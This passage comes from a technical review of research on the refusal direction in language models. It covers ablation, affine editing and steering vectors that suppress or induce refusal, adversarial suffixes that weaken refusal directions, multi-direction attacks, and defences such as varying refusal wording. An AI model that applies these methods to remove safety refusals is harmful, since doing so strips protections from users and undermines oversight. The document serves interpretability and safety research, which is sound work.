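Ablation pushes the component along the refusal direction well below the harmless average for both the harmful and the harmless prompt, and subtraction does the same for the harmless prompt. Marshall and colleagues recommend setting the component to the harmless average, a method they call affine concept editing. Setting it to the harmful average instead can induce refusal.

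Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models. The clearest case was an RWKV model, a recurrent network that carries information forward in a running state and has no standard attention. Ablation reduced its output to strings of digits and word fragments, whereas setting the component to its average on harmless prompts suppressed refusal and kept the text coherent. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. The success of plain ablation in the models of the 2024 study therefore depends partly on where their activations lie.

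The affine account still relies on a single direction. It supports the control claim but provides some evidence against the representation claim. If the component along r measured the whole inclination to refuse, two prompts with the same component should be equally likely to be refused. After the edit, harmful and harmless prompts produced much more similar behavior than under steering, but some difference remained. In Llama 3 8B, the difference nearly vanished only when the edit went somewhat beyond the two averages. A more thorough method of erasing linear information didn't help, and in many cases made things worse. The vectors may have been imprecise, or some of what drives refusal may lie outside the direction.

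### Eleven directions with nearly the same effect

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as when a request is incomplete, requires abilities the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain this, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. The directions for unsafe requests were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

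These cosines don't show that the model has 11 ways of refusing, because a difference in means contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including their subject matter. Hate speech and incomplete questions would give different vectors even if the model refused both in the same way.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations of 200 prompts, chosen so that each unmodified model refused exactly half the harmful ones and half the harmless ones. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals of harmful prompts to between 92% and 100%, and over-refusal to between 93% and 100%. The other two models gave similar results, except that the direction for incomplete requests had very little effect in Qwen 7B at the chosen strength. The results at lower strengths matter more, because directions can't be compared when a model refuses everything. At those strengths,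 refusal and over-refusal also rose together for every direction, though more gradually for the non-safety categories.

The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. The researchers steered the models on harmful requests and had another language model classify the refusals. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person always produced refusals based on the model's limitations. Asked about stealing money, for example, it typically answered that an AI is unable to steal. The safety directions mostly produced moral or legal objections. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where even the direction for treating the model as a person led most often to safety objections.

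Ablation separated the categories more clearly. After ablation of the safety direction, refusals of unsafe requests collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in four non-safety categories. In a second test, the researchers pooled harmful prompts that the models normally refuse, and measured how many of these refusals each ablation reversed:

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
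|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The low figures for the general safety direction are hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the other test. The success of the mixture is easier to explain, and so is the contrast between adding directions and ablating them. In a simple example, 11 directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 between every pair. Each consists of a shared part and a part of its own, and has a cosine of √0.5, or 0.71, with the shared line. If refusal depends on the component along that line, adding any of the 11 directions works, and the added vector need only be 1/0.71, or about 1.4, times as long as one along the line itself. Ablation can't be scaled up in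 this way, because it removes only the component that the activation already has along the ablated direction. If an activation lies on the shared line, ablating one category's direction removes 0.71², or half, of its component along that line. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels their individual parts, which raises the cosine with the shared line to 0.96, so ablating the average removes 92%.

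The real cosines are less regular, but Joad and colleagues found other evidence of a shared part. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Some refusal-linked entries recurred across many categories, but more appeared in only one or a few, and these often corresponded to a style, such as a legal disclaimer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two kinds of refusal and likewise splits them into a common direction and parts specific to each type.

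The claim that one direction controls refusal is therefore well supported, provided it means that any one of many directions can induce refusal and that a well-chosen one can remove it. There is less support for the claim that one direction represents refusal, because the shared direction may represent a general inclination to refuse but doesn't capture the reason for refusing or the form of the answer. Ablating a direction derived from one category of refusal can also leave refusals in another.

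### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions using optimisation rather than averages. Adding more of such a direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Their directions worked about as well as the difference in means when ablated, and better on average when subtracted. They also did less damage, lowering TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points. The difference in means is therefore a good estimate of a direction that controls refusal, but not the best one.

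Next they looked for several perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ negative and at least one positive,

also has the two properties. These combinations form a cone. The requirement on λ matters because subtracting one of the directions could cancel the effect of another. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the dimension rose, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked poorly, and this happened sooner in small models. A possible reason is that larger models have longer activations (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest), which leaves room for more perpendicular directions that affect refusal.

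A cone of refusal directions is compatible with a single flat decision boundary. In the example where the model refuses when two numbers add up to more than 10, every direction between the two axes passes both tests. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, but the boundary is a straight line with only one normal. The cones rule out a unique direction that controls refusal, but they don't show that the model decides whether to refuse in several different ways.

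Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether the directions act independently. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers compute their results from the whole activation and may then add less along the second direction. When the researchers compared the difference-in-means direction with an optimised direction perpendicular to it, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

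They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They searched for directions that were independent of the difference in means and of each other, and found several whose ablation suppressed refusal much more often than ablating a random vector did. Each further direction was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions at once worked better, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain.

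Optimisation might find vectors that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether input text can affect these directions. They searched for adversarial suffixes that would both elicit compliance and weaken one of the independent directions. The suffixes weakened it considerably, and 36% of the attacks succeeded, about the same rate as for ablating that direction. Because the search rewarded weakening the direction, this shows that text can weaken it, but not that attacks usually do.

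Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple independent mechanisms produce refusal. The gains from ablating several directions together support a weaker conclusion, that several separate signals contribute to it. The two-number example would show the same gains, because each axis adds its own amount to a single total. The researchers acknowledge a limitation in their method, which is that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers. They had produced the compliant targets by ablating the difference in means, so they were searching for other ways to imitate the effect of the original direction and may have missed mechanisms that behave differently.

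### Recognising harm and refusing

Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in means doesn't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by looking at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

At an earlier point in the model's processing of the prompt, the activations for harmful requests that it went on to answer were closer to those for other harmful requests. At a later point, they were closer to those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore reflect whether a request is harmful before they reflect whether the model will answer it.

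Zhao and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so this test couldn't tell them apart. The researchers therefore used what they call a reply inversion task, in which they followed a request with a question about whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction usually left it as "No".

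The interpretation of this second result is disputable. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary of the work, a reader pointed out that a model that says "No" to the question is answering it, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction may simply trigger words that mean refusal. An example in their slides supports the objection. When asked the question about a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but it answers "No" when the refusal direction is added. If that "No" were a judgment, the model would now consider bomb-making harmless. More likely, the direction makes "No" more probable whatever the question. If so, an unchanged "No" for harmless requests is weak evidence that the model's judgment of harm stayed the same.

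The experiment still shows that the two directions have different effects, since only the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues also report that some jailbreak prompts reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained strong. Retraining models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. Suppressing refusal may therefore not remove the information that a request is harmful.

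Harmfulness itself may not have a single direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each type of harm. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose weights form a direction. In all layers but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared size of the 55 probes. This result alone would strongly suggest one harmfulness direction, but when the researchers removed each probe's direction and trained new probes on what was left, the new probes were also highly accurate. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, and the probes were much less accurate on unfamiliar data. The sample may have made the probes more alike.

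After ablation of all 55 directions, the model responded safely to 91% of harmful requests, compared with 89% before. A direction can therefore carry readable information about harm without being necessary for refusal. A model can hold the same information in several copies, and removing one copy changes little if the model also uses the others.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines how a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, gets from recognising harm to refusing. Adding a harm direction during a single pass through the network raised the probability of a refusal word for only about two layers, and the effect was gone at the output. Adding the same direction again for every new token of the answer largely restored refusal. In this model, the harm signal seems to act repeatedly as the answer is generated, rather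 than through one decision at the end of the prompt.

### How steering works inside the model

Cheng and colleagues studied which parts of a model carry the effect of a refusal vector. They treated the model as a graph whose edges run from the output of one part to the input of a later one. They ran the model with and without steering and estimated how much each edge contributed to the difference in the answer, then let steering affect only the most important edges and reset the others to their unsteered values. Between 8% and 11% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the choice of words. The remaining edges recovered almost none of it.

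In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, researchers compared vectors from three sources: the difference in means, training on examples of the desired answers, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but about 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas a random circuit twice as large carried less than 10%. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore act through nearly the same parts of the model, which makes the similar effects of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions less surprising.

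The study also helps explain why a fixed vector has such consistent effects across prompts. An attention head calculates scores that determine how much it reads from each earlier token, then copies information, called values, from those tokens. Freezing the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average, but freezing the values reduced it by 64%. Cheng and colleagues added the same vector at every token, and the weights that a head gives to the tokens sum to 1. The head therefore picks up the same extra contribution whichever tokens it reads from, apart from a scaling factor that depends on the prompt. In several heads, this contribution raised the probability of words related to prohibition or harm.

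An adversarial suffix and a steering vector can both suppress refusal, but they can do so in different ways. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined shifted the model's attention away from the request, whereas a steering vector changes the information that attention heads copy. Similar behaviour after two attacks is therefore poor evidence that they act on the same mechanism.

The steering circuit also can't be equated with the model's normal refusal circuit, because all its edges come after the point where the researchers added the vector. The analysis therefore leaves out the earlier steps that recognise a harmful request, and several separate processes could feed into the same later parts. The researchers also tested each vector at only one layer per model.

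*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tests this possibility in Gemma 2 9B by comparing two groups of features, one associated with refusing unsafe content and the other with deflecting questions about the model itself. The two groups affect the output differently, which could mean that the model has two refusal circuits or that two detectors feed one shared circuit. Ablating the features at several depths favoured separate circuits, because the groups' effects remained mostly distinct into the late layers. However, ablating the content-safety features late in the network also affected prompts about the model itself, though the estimate of that effect was imprecise (0.65, interval 0.05 to 1.35). The same ablation changed some first-person refusals into impersonal warnings, so phrasing is part of what these features control.

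These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, whose three vectors all targeted the same kind of refusal. A model could use one set of later parts for refusing dangerous requests and a partly different set for deflecting questions about itself. The mechanism claim is therefore the least well supported of the three. In the models studied so far, recognising harm and producing a refusal are separable steps, and several signals affect whether the model refuses. It is still unclear whether those signals combine into one final decision, and the answer may depend on the kind of refusal.

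## Do the vision theorems predict when one direction overrides refusal?

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that a single perturbation can change an image classifier's output on most images if the normals to its decision boundary near different images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, or if the boundary curves along the same directions near different images. The proofs don't require the inputs to be images, so the theorems also apply to refusal if there is a well-defined boundary between refusing and complying and it meets one of these conditions. The evidence for the first condition is encouraging but indirect, and no published study appears to have tested the second.

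### Restating the theorems for refusal

The input becomes the activation h that a prompt produces at one place in the model, and the two labels become refusing and complying. Locating the boundary takes a score that changes sign between them. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, used one that compares two fixed replies to the same request, one that declines and one that starts to help:

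F(h) = log p(refusal) − log p(compliance).

The paper prints a ratio of the two logarithms, but that would fall as refusal became more likely. Their difference fits the paper's description of a log likelihood ratio. The score F, called the refusal margin, is positive when the model favours the refusal and zero on the boundary. The boundary normal is the direction of F's gradient, along which F changes fastest.

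| In the theorems | For refusal | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Activation produced by a prompt | Yes, at one place in the model |
| Two labels | Refusing and complying | Only for a fixed pair of replies |
| Boundary normal | Gradient of the refusal margin at the boundary | Yes |
| Either v or −v changes the label | v turns refusals into compliance | Only under a stronger assumption |
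| Limit on the length of v | The model must still write competent text | Not directly |
| Curvature of the boundary | Second derivatives of the refusal margin | Yes |

After the last layer, the flat model is exact for a choice between two tokens. The language model scores each next token k by taking the dot product of the activation h with a fixed vector w_k. Suppose it will begin its answer with either "I", as in "I'm sorry", or "Sure". Ignoring a constant, "I" scores higher when (w_I − w_Sure)·h is positive. The boundary is therefore a plane with the same normal, w_I − w_Sure, for every prompt, and adding one vector moves every refused prompt towards compliance. Earlier in the model, h still passes through more layers, which can curve the boundary so that its normal differs between prompts. The flat model is only an approximation there, and its accuracy has to be measured.

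### Where the match breaks down

In the flat-boundary theorem, either v or −v can change the label, because images lie on both sides of a boundary. Refused prompts all start on the same side, so one vector with one sign could work for all of them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a vector exists. Two refused prompts could have opposite normals, which lie in a one-dimensional subspace, but any vector that moved one prompt towards the boundary would move the other away. The attacker needs the normals, all pointing from refusal towards compliance, to share a component. If the cosine between pairs of normals averages p, the mean cosine between the normals and their average direction is about √p, which is 0.5 for p = 0.25.

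The theorems also concern vectors of limited length, and ablation has no fixed limit. Let d be the distance from h to a flat boundary, and let c be the cosine between the refusal direction r and the boundary normal, with both pointing towards refusal. Ablation moves h back along r by its whole component h·r, which brings it closer to the boundary by (h·r)c. The model therefore complies if

(h·r)c ≥ d.

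The angle alone can't predict whether ablation will succeed, because the size of the removed component also matters. If the component is 7 and the cosine between the ablated direction and the boundary's normal is 0.5, ablation crosses any boundary up to 3.5 away. With a cosine of 0.1, it works if the component is ten times the distance to the boundary. Attackers also tend to ablate throughout the model, which is a series of perturbations, while the theorems describe only one.

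The attacker has to keep the text coherent, rather than keep the perturbation invisible as in vision. A limit on the perturbation's length treats all directions alike, but two equally long changes to an activation can damage the text by very different amounts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives a natural unit for steering strength, which is the gap between the average activations of two contrasting kinds of response, measured along the steering direction. However, a change of one unit may not reach the decision boundary, and the text may deteriorate before the change is large enough to do so.

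The hardest mismatch is that an image gets one label, whereas a model writing a 200-token reply makes 200 choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones. If the model had an independent 1% chance of turning back to refusal at each token, only 13% of its 200-token replies would avoid a refusal. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) points out that earlier work on the decision boundaries of language models used specially designed classification tasks and left open how to construct a boundary for free text. Researchers who study refusal usually simplify by comparing two fixed replies or looking only at the first token. Both methods give a usable boundary, but for a smaller decision than the one that matters to an attacker.

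### How long a vector has to be

Suppose the boundary near an activation is flat and lies at distance 1. Adding a vector of length L moves the activation Lc towards the boundary, where c is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the boundary's normal. The activation reaches the boundary when Lc = 1, so the vector needs a length of 1/c.

| Angle to the normal | Cosine c | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
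| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 2 |
| 73° | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| 84° | 0.1 | 10 |
| 90° | 0 | never crosses |

For a prompt at distance d from the boundary, the length is d/c. This prediction is sharper than the theorem's bound, which allows for a badly chosen vector. If the normals lie in three dimensions and the vector has to work on 90% of prompts, the bound is about 29d.

A flat boundary lets many different directions control refusal, as the cones of refusal directions illustrated. These directions should all look alike at high strength, because each then pushes every prompt across the boundary. They should differ at moderate strength, where a vector with half the cosine to the boundary's normal needs twice the length for the same effect.

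### Testing the prediction on eleven directions

The 11 category-specific refusal directions of Joad and colleagues allow a rough test. The study reports the cosines between the directions in Gemma 2 9B and the share of harmless prompts the model refused when steered along each one at relative strengths of 1, 3, 6 and 10. The directions had similar effects at strength 10. At strength 3, the seven directions based on safety, professional advice or over-refusal made the model refuse 56% to 82% of harmless prompts, compared with 38% to 40% for the other four.

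The flat model also predicts how much extra strength the weaker directions need. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person has a cosine of 0.41 with the crime direction. If the crime direction is the boundary normal, the weaker direction should need 1/0.41, or 2.4, times the strength for the same effect. The measured ratio was 2.0, since the weaker direction caused 66% over-refusal at strength 6 and the crime direction reached the same rate at strength 3. The table repeats the calculation for all four weaker directions, using linear interpolation between the tested strengths of the crime direction.

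| Direction | Cosine with crime direction | Over-refusal at strength 6 | Predicted ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate requests | 0.57 | 71% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.48 | 69% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 66% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 47% | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The flat model predicts the right order and ratios close to the observed ones, which is surprisingly good for such a simple model. But this result depends on treating the crime direction as the normal, which can't be quite correct. In the flat model, no direction can be more efficient than the normal, yet at strength 3 the professional advice direction caused 82% over-refusal and the crime direction only 66%. With the advice direction as the reference, the order of the four is still right, but the predicted ratios (1.5 to 2.1) are lower than the observed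 ones (2.3 to 3.6).

The paper also reports an over-refusal rate of 50% for the unsteered model but only 20% to 29% at the weakest steering strength. Adding a refusal direction shouldn't reduce over-refusal, so the two sets of figures may come from different prompts. That would matter less for comparing directions at the same strength. In Llama 3 8B at a moderate strength, the same four directions were again the weakest. The model refused 46% to 55% of harmful prompts with them, 56% to 60% with the other seven, and 44% without steering.

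The finding that distinct refusal directions have similar steering effects is compatible with the flat model, and the differences at lower strengths mildly support it. They suggest that refusal depends largely on how far an activation moves along some shared direction, but they don't show what that direction is or whether each prompt's own normal is close to it.

### Why refusals that start alike might share a direction

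Labunets, whose study of OLMo 2 1B appeared in August 2026, traces the concentration of refusal to something quite mundane, which is that most refusals in the training data begin with the same words. For a refusal that starts with token r, training lowers −log p_r. The gradient of this quantity with respect to the model's final activation is

g = −w_r + Σ p_k w_k,

where p_k is the probability of token k and the sum runs over all tokens. Moving the activation against g takes it towards w_r and away from the average of the tokens that the model currently expects. If every refusal starts with "I", the same vector −w_r appears in the gradient of every prompt, and the gradients point in similar directions unless their second terms differ a great deal. Varied openings put different vectors in that place.

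These gradients are the study's closest equivalent to boundary normals, because each is perpendicular to the surface of activations that give token r the same probability. However, Labunets computes each gradient at the prompt's own activation, which may be far from the boundary. Each gradient also concerns a single opening word, whereas a model can refuse in many ways.

To measure how concentrated the gradients are, Labunets makes them the rows of a matrix and computes its stable rank, which is the sum of the matrix's squared entries divided by its largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows are parallel, and m if their weight is spread evenly over m perpendicular directions. For rows of length 1, a stable rank of s means that the squared cosine between the rows and the best single direction averages 1/s. If the rows were boundary normals with consistent signs in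 the flat model, a typical prompt would therefore need a vector along that direction about √s times as long as the distance to its boundary. This factor is 1 for a stable rank of 1, 1.7 for 3, and 4 for 16.

Labunets records the first token of each refusal in a matrix, with a 1 in that token's column and 0 elsewhere, and proves that the matrix's stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token. For 80 refusals, the stable rank is 1 if they all begin with "I" and 16 if 16 first tokens are used five times each. If half of the refusals begin with "I", it is 2 however varied the other half is. Adding a few unusual refusals to a large collection of refusals that begin with "I'm sorry" would therefore barely raise the stable rank.

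A spread at the last layer doesn't guarantee a similar spread in the middle of the model. Labunets proves that if the same invertible matrix connects the gradients at two layers for every prompt, it changes their stable rank by a factor of at most κ², where κ is the matrix's greatest stretch divided by its smallest. This guarantee is weak because even κ = 3 allows the rank to rise or fall by a factor of 9, and a real transformer doesn't apply the same matrix to every prompt. In measurements with 80 prompts and between 1 and 16 openings, however, the stable rank of the gradients was roughly twice as high in the middle of the model as at the last layer.

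### From gradients to the refusal direction

OLMo's developers released the model at several stages of training, so Labunets could check when the refusal direction appears. Before refusal training, the model refused little, and ablating the direction made almost no difference. After the first round of training on example answers, ablation suppressed refusals. Its effect was much larger at the later stages, although the direction hardly changed. These stages differ in data and method, so the comparison can't show which part of the training made the model more vulnerable.

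Training changes a model's activations only by changing its weights. Labunets therefore took one very small training step for each prompt, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the weights. The target answers were refusals, compliant answers that the model gives after ablation, or random English words. Steps towards refusals moved activations along the difference in means, while steps towards the other two kinds of answer moved them the opposite way, mainly in the middle of the model. Across seven sets of prompts, the main axis of these movements had an average cosine of 0.56 with the difference in means. This is far above chance in 2,048 dimensions, but the axis accounts for only 31% of the refusal direction's squared length.

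Labunets also subtracted the average harmless activation from the activation of each of 60 harmful prompts. The stable rank was about 1 to 3, both for these differences and for the movements caused by training on refusals. The maximum possible is 60, so this is a strong concentration, but part of it reflects the gap between the two averages. Suppose all harmful prompts share a shift of length 3, and each also varies by another 3 in a different direction. The stable rank is then (9 + 9)/9 = 2, even though the individual variation has no preferred direction. A low stable rank shows that harmful prompts share a large shift, but that shift may not be the cause of the refusal.

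### Varied refusals as a defence

If repeated refusal openings concentrate refusal in one direction, more varied openings should spread it across more directions and make it harder to remove. Labunets first tested this in the unmodified model using sets of 80 harmful prompts whose reference refusals began in 1 to 16 different ways. In sets with more openings, the activation differences had a higher stable rank and ablation removed slightly fewer refusals. But the sets contained different prompts, so their subject matter could also explain the result.

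In a fine-tuning experiment, Labunets held the prompts fixed and trained separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 ordinary chemistry questions, which it had no reason to refuse. Each copy's training refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, equally often. For a fair comparison, Labunets used the first saved version of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions. More openings again went with a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in the refusal rate after ablation.

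Labunets tracked the effect of ablation throughout training for two of the copies. Ablation reduced the refusal rate by at most 0.55 (22 of 40 questions) with 8 openings and 0.375 (15 of 40) with 16. The difference of seven questions could easily be partly chance, especially since each figure is the largest of several measurements. The overall trend across the experiments is better evidence than these two figures.

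The defence is attractive because it costs almost nothing: a developer only has to reword the refusals in the training data. Its effect in this study was partial, since ablation still removed many refusals with 16 openings. The study also has several limitations:

- It covers one small model, mostly with English prompts. Nobody can tell from it whether the effect is larger or smaller in models with hundreds of times as many weights.
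- Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts on which the attack was then tested. This favours the attacker, and it leaves open how well the direction would work on new prompts.
- The theory covers only the first token and only training on example refusals, not preference optimisation.
- The attack removed only one direction.

The restriction to single-direction attacks is the most serious limitation for anyone considering the defence. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions, an attacker who removes one will do worse than before, but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for all three. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) intervenes on several directions at once, arguing that a single vector can't capture everything that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Labunets left such attacks out, noting that they help the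 attacker only if the model keeps its abilities and the extra directions work across prompts. The study concludes that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence by themselves.

### Activation differences are not boundary normals

The flat-boundary theorem concerns normals to the boundary, while most of Labunets' measurements concern differences between activations. A normal and a difference can point in different directions even in a simple case. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the average harmful activation differs from the average harmless one by (1, 1). Within each group, the two numbers are independent and Gaussian, with variances of 9 and 1.

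The best straight line for separating the groups gives less weight to the noisier number. Its normal is the difference in means with each part divided by the corresponding variance, which is (1/9, 1). The cosine between this normal and (1, 1) is

(1/9 + 1) / (√2 × √(1/81 + 1)) ≈ 0.78,

or an angle of about 39°. A vector along the difference in means would have to be 1/0.78, or 1.28, times as long as one along the normal. The gap can be larger. With the same variances but a difference of (3, 1), the cosine is 0.6. With variances of 100 and 1 and a difference of (10, 1), it is about 0.2, and the vector has to be five times as long.

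In practice, this gap may be small. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared the difference in means with a direction optimised to separate harmful from harmless prompts. In 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights, the two were about 9° apart on average. At that angle, a vector along the difference in means is just over 1% longer than it needs to be.

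The researcher found much larger angles between directions obtained by reading the activations in different ways. One method combined the activations across a whole prompt to get a harm direction, and the other used a single activation, as is usual for estimating the refusal direction. In four chat models, the two directions were 73° to 75° apart on average, depending on the layer, with individual values from 63° to 85°. The cosines of these average angles are about 0.26 to 0.30, so if the refusal direction were the boundary normal, a vector along the harm direction would have to be 3.3 to 3.8 times as long as one along the normal to cross the boundary.

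Both directions nevertheless distinguished harmful from harmless prompts very well. Even when Llorente-Saguer applied each direction to activations read by the other direction's method, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one in 91% to 99% of random pairs. Harmful prompts were also about as easy to detect in models whose refusal direction had already been removed. Two directions can therefore separate the same prompts almost perfectly despite a large angle between them, so good separation doesn't identify the boundary normal. We also can't tell from the measured angle whether harm and refusal are distinct features, because the two methods use different activations.

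Any fitted classifier also differs from the model itself, because the classifier finds whatever separates two groups of activations, while the model's boundary depends on what its later layers respond to. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example with refusals and wrong answers instead of harmful and harmless requests. A direction that changes the model's output was 81° from the normal of a classifier separating the two groups, yet pushing activations along either direction strengthened the same internal feature. If the classifier's normal were also the normal of the model's boundary, a push along the other direction should have to be about six times as long as one along the normal.

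### Evidence closer to the normals

Yu and colleagues came closer to the model's own boundary by using the refusal margin. They considered the perturbation of limited length that lowers the margin most for a given prompt. If the boundary is flat, this worst-case perturbation points along the normal. They report that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation. To remove the direction, they set the activation's component along it to the average for harmless prompts, because setting the component to zero had made the models noticeably worse. Their result supports the idea that the difference in means has a substantial component along the normals for many prompts. However, the result compares the perturbations' effects, and perturbations at different angles can have similar effects if their lengths differ.

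They also examined four kinds of text-based attack on three models. For each kind, they averaged the change in activation over the prompts on which the attack succeeded, and the average pointed clearly away from refusal along the usual direction. Restoring the component along that direction to its normal level for harmful requests sharply reduced the success of all four. This shared effect is informative because the attacks alter text in very different ways. However, the theorem is about the normals of individual prompts, and an average can hide a lot of variation between prompts.

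*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) makes the measurement that the theorem requires, but for multiple-choice questions with the options A, B and C instead of refusal. For each prompt, it computes the gradients of the score differences between pairs of options and scales them to length 1. It then finds the subspace in which these gradients are concentrated. If every prompt had the same gradients, two dimensions would be enough, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. The method selected between 4 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model, so the normals varied from prompt to prompt, but within a small subspace. Random vectors from this subspace had a much weaker effect than the part of the steering vector inside it. Similarly, in the vision experiments, random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled fewer images than a carefully chosen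 perturbation.

A researcher could do the same with the refusal margin. The result is uncertain, because there is some evidence that refusal is less concentrated than multiple choice. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares harmful requests that a model refused with ones it answered, and finds that the difference is spread over many directions, though it may overstate the spread because it used only 70 prompts.

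### The missing test of curvature

All this evidence concerns the flat model. The theorem for curved boundaries has not been tested on refusal, even though the paper that proves it presents curvature as the better explanation in vision. The theorem would apply if the boundary bent around refused prompts along shared directions. A vector could then turn refusals into compliance even if it were perpendicular to every normal, so a search based on differences in means might never find it.

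Researchers could repeat the CIFAR-10 test of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with refused prompts in place of images and the refusal margin in place of the class scores. They would use the second derivatives of the margin to find the few directions along which the boundary bends most around one set of prompts, then check whether it bends the same way around a second set. They would then compare random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions with vectors of the same length from the subspace of normals and from the whole space, counting only coherent answers.

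Size is not an obstacle in small models, since an activation in OLMo 2 1B has 2,048 numbers, fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The second set of prompts is essential because averaging always produces some directions with high curvature on the prompts used to find them. The researchers would also have to measure the margin up to the point where the model changes its answer, because the theorem requires the curved shape to hold over that whole distance.

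The two models predict different effects from reversing a vector v that suppresses refusal on a given prompt. If the boundary is flat, −v will strengthen refusal, but if the boundary bends around the prompt, −v can suppress it too. Adding the usual refusal direction induces refusal, and subtracting it suppresses refusal. This fits the flat model but is not evidence about directions perpendicular to the boundary's normals, and those are the directions that matter for curvature.

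If the model can only refuse or comply, a boundary that bends around the refusing side must bend away from the other. Curvature would therefore make refusals easier to break along these directions without making harmless prompts easier to push into refusal. We would have reason to suspect curvature if both adding and subtracting a vector weakened refusal but caused little over-refusal, provided the answers stayed coherent enough to rule out general damage to the model.

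## Do random or unrelated directions also weaken refusal?

The directions discussed so far all came from comparing refused prompts with answered ones, or harmful prompts with harmless ones. If a vector unrelated to refusal, such as a random one, can also make a model comply, the boundary between refusing and complying may be very close to most refused prompts, or it may bend so that many directions cross it. Alternatively, the vector may be damaging the model.

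### What the flat and curved models predict

An activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and any given boundary's normal is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in magnitude. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D, half of all random vectors point away from it and never reach it at any length. A typical vector from the other half has to be about 64D long to reach it.

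The component along the normal varies from one random vector to the next, roughly along a bell curve, so the flat model also predicts how many vectors of each length will succeed:

| Length of the random vector | Share that cross a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 16D | 0.003% |
| 32D | 2.3% |
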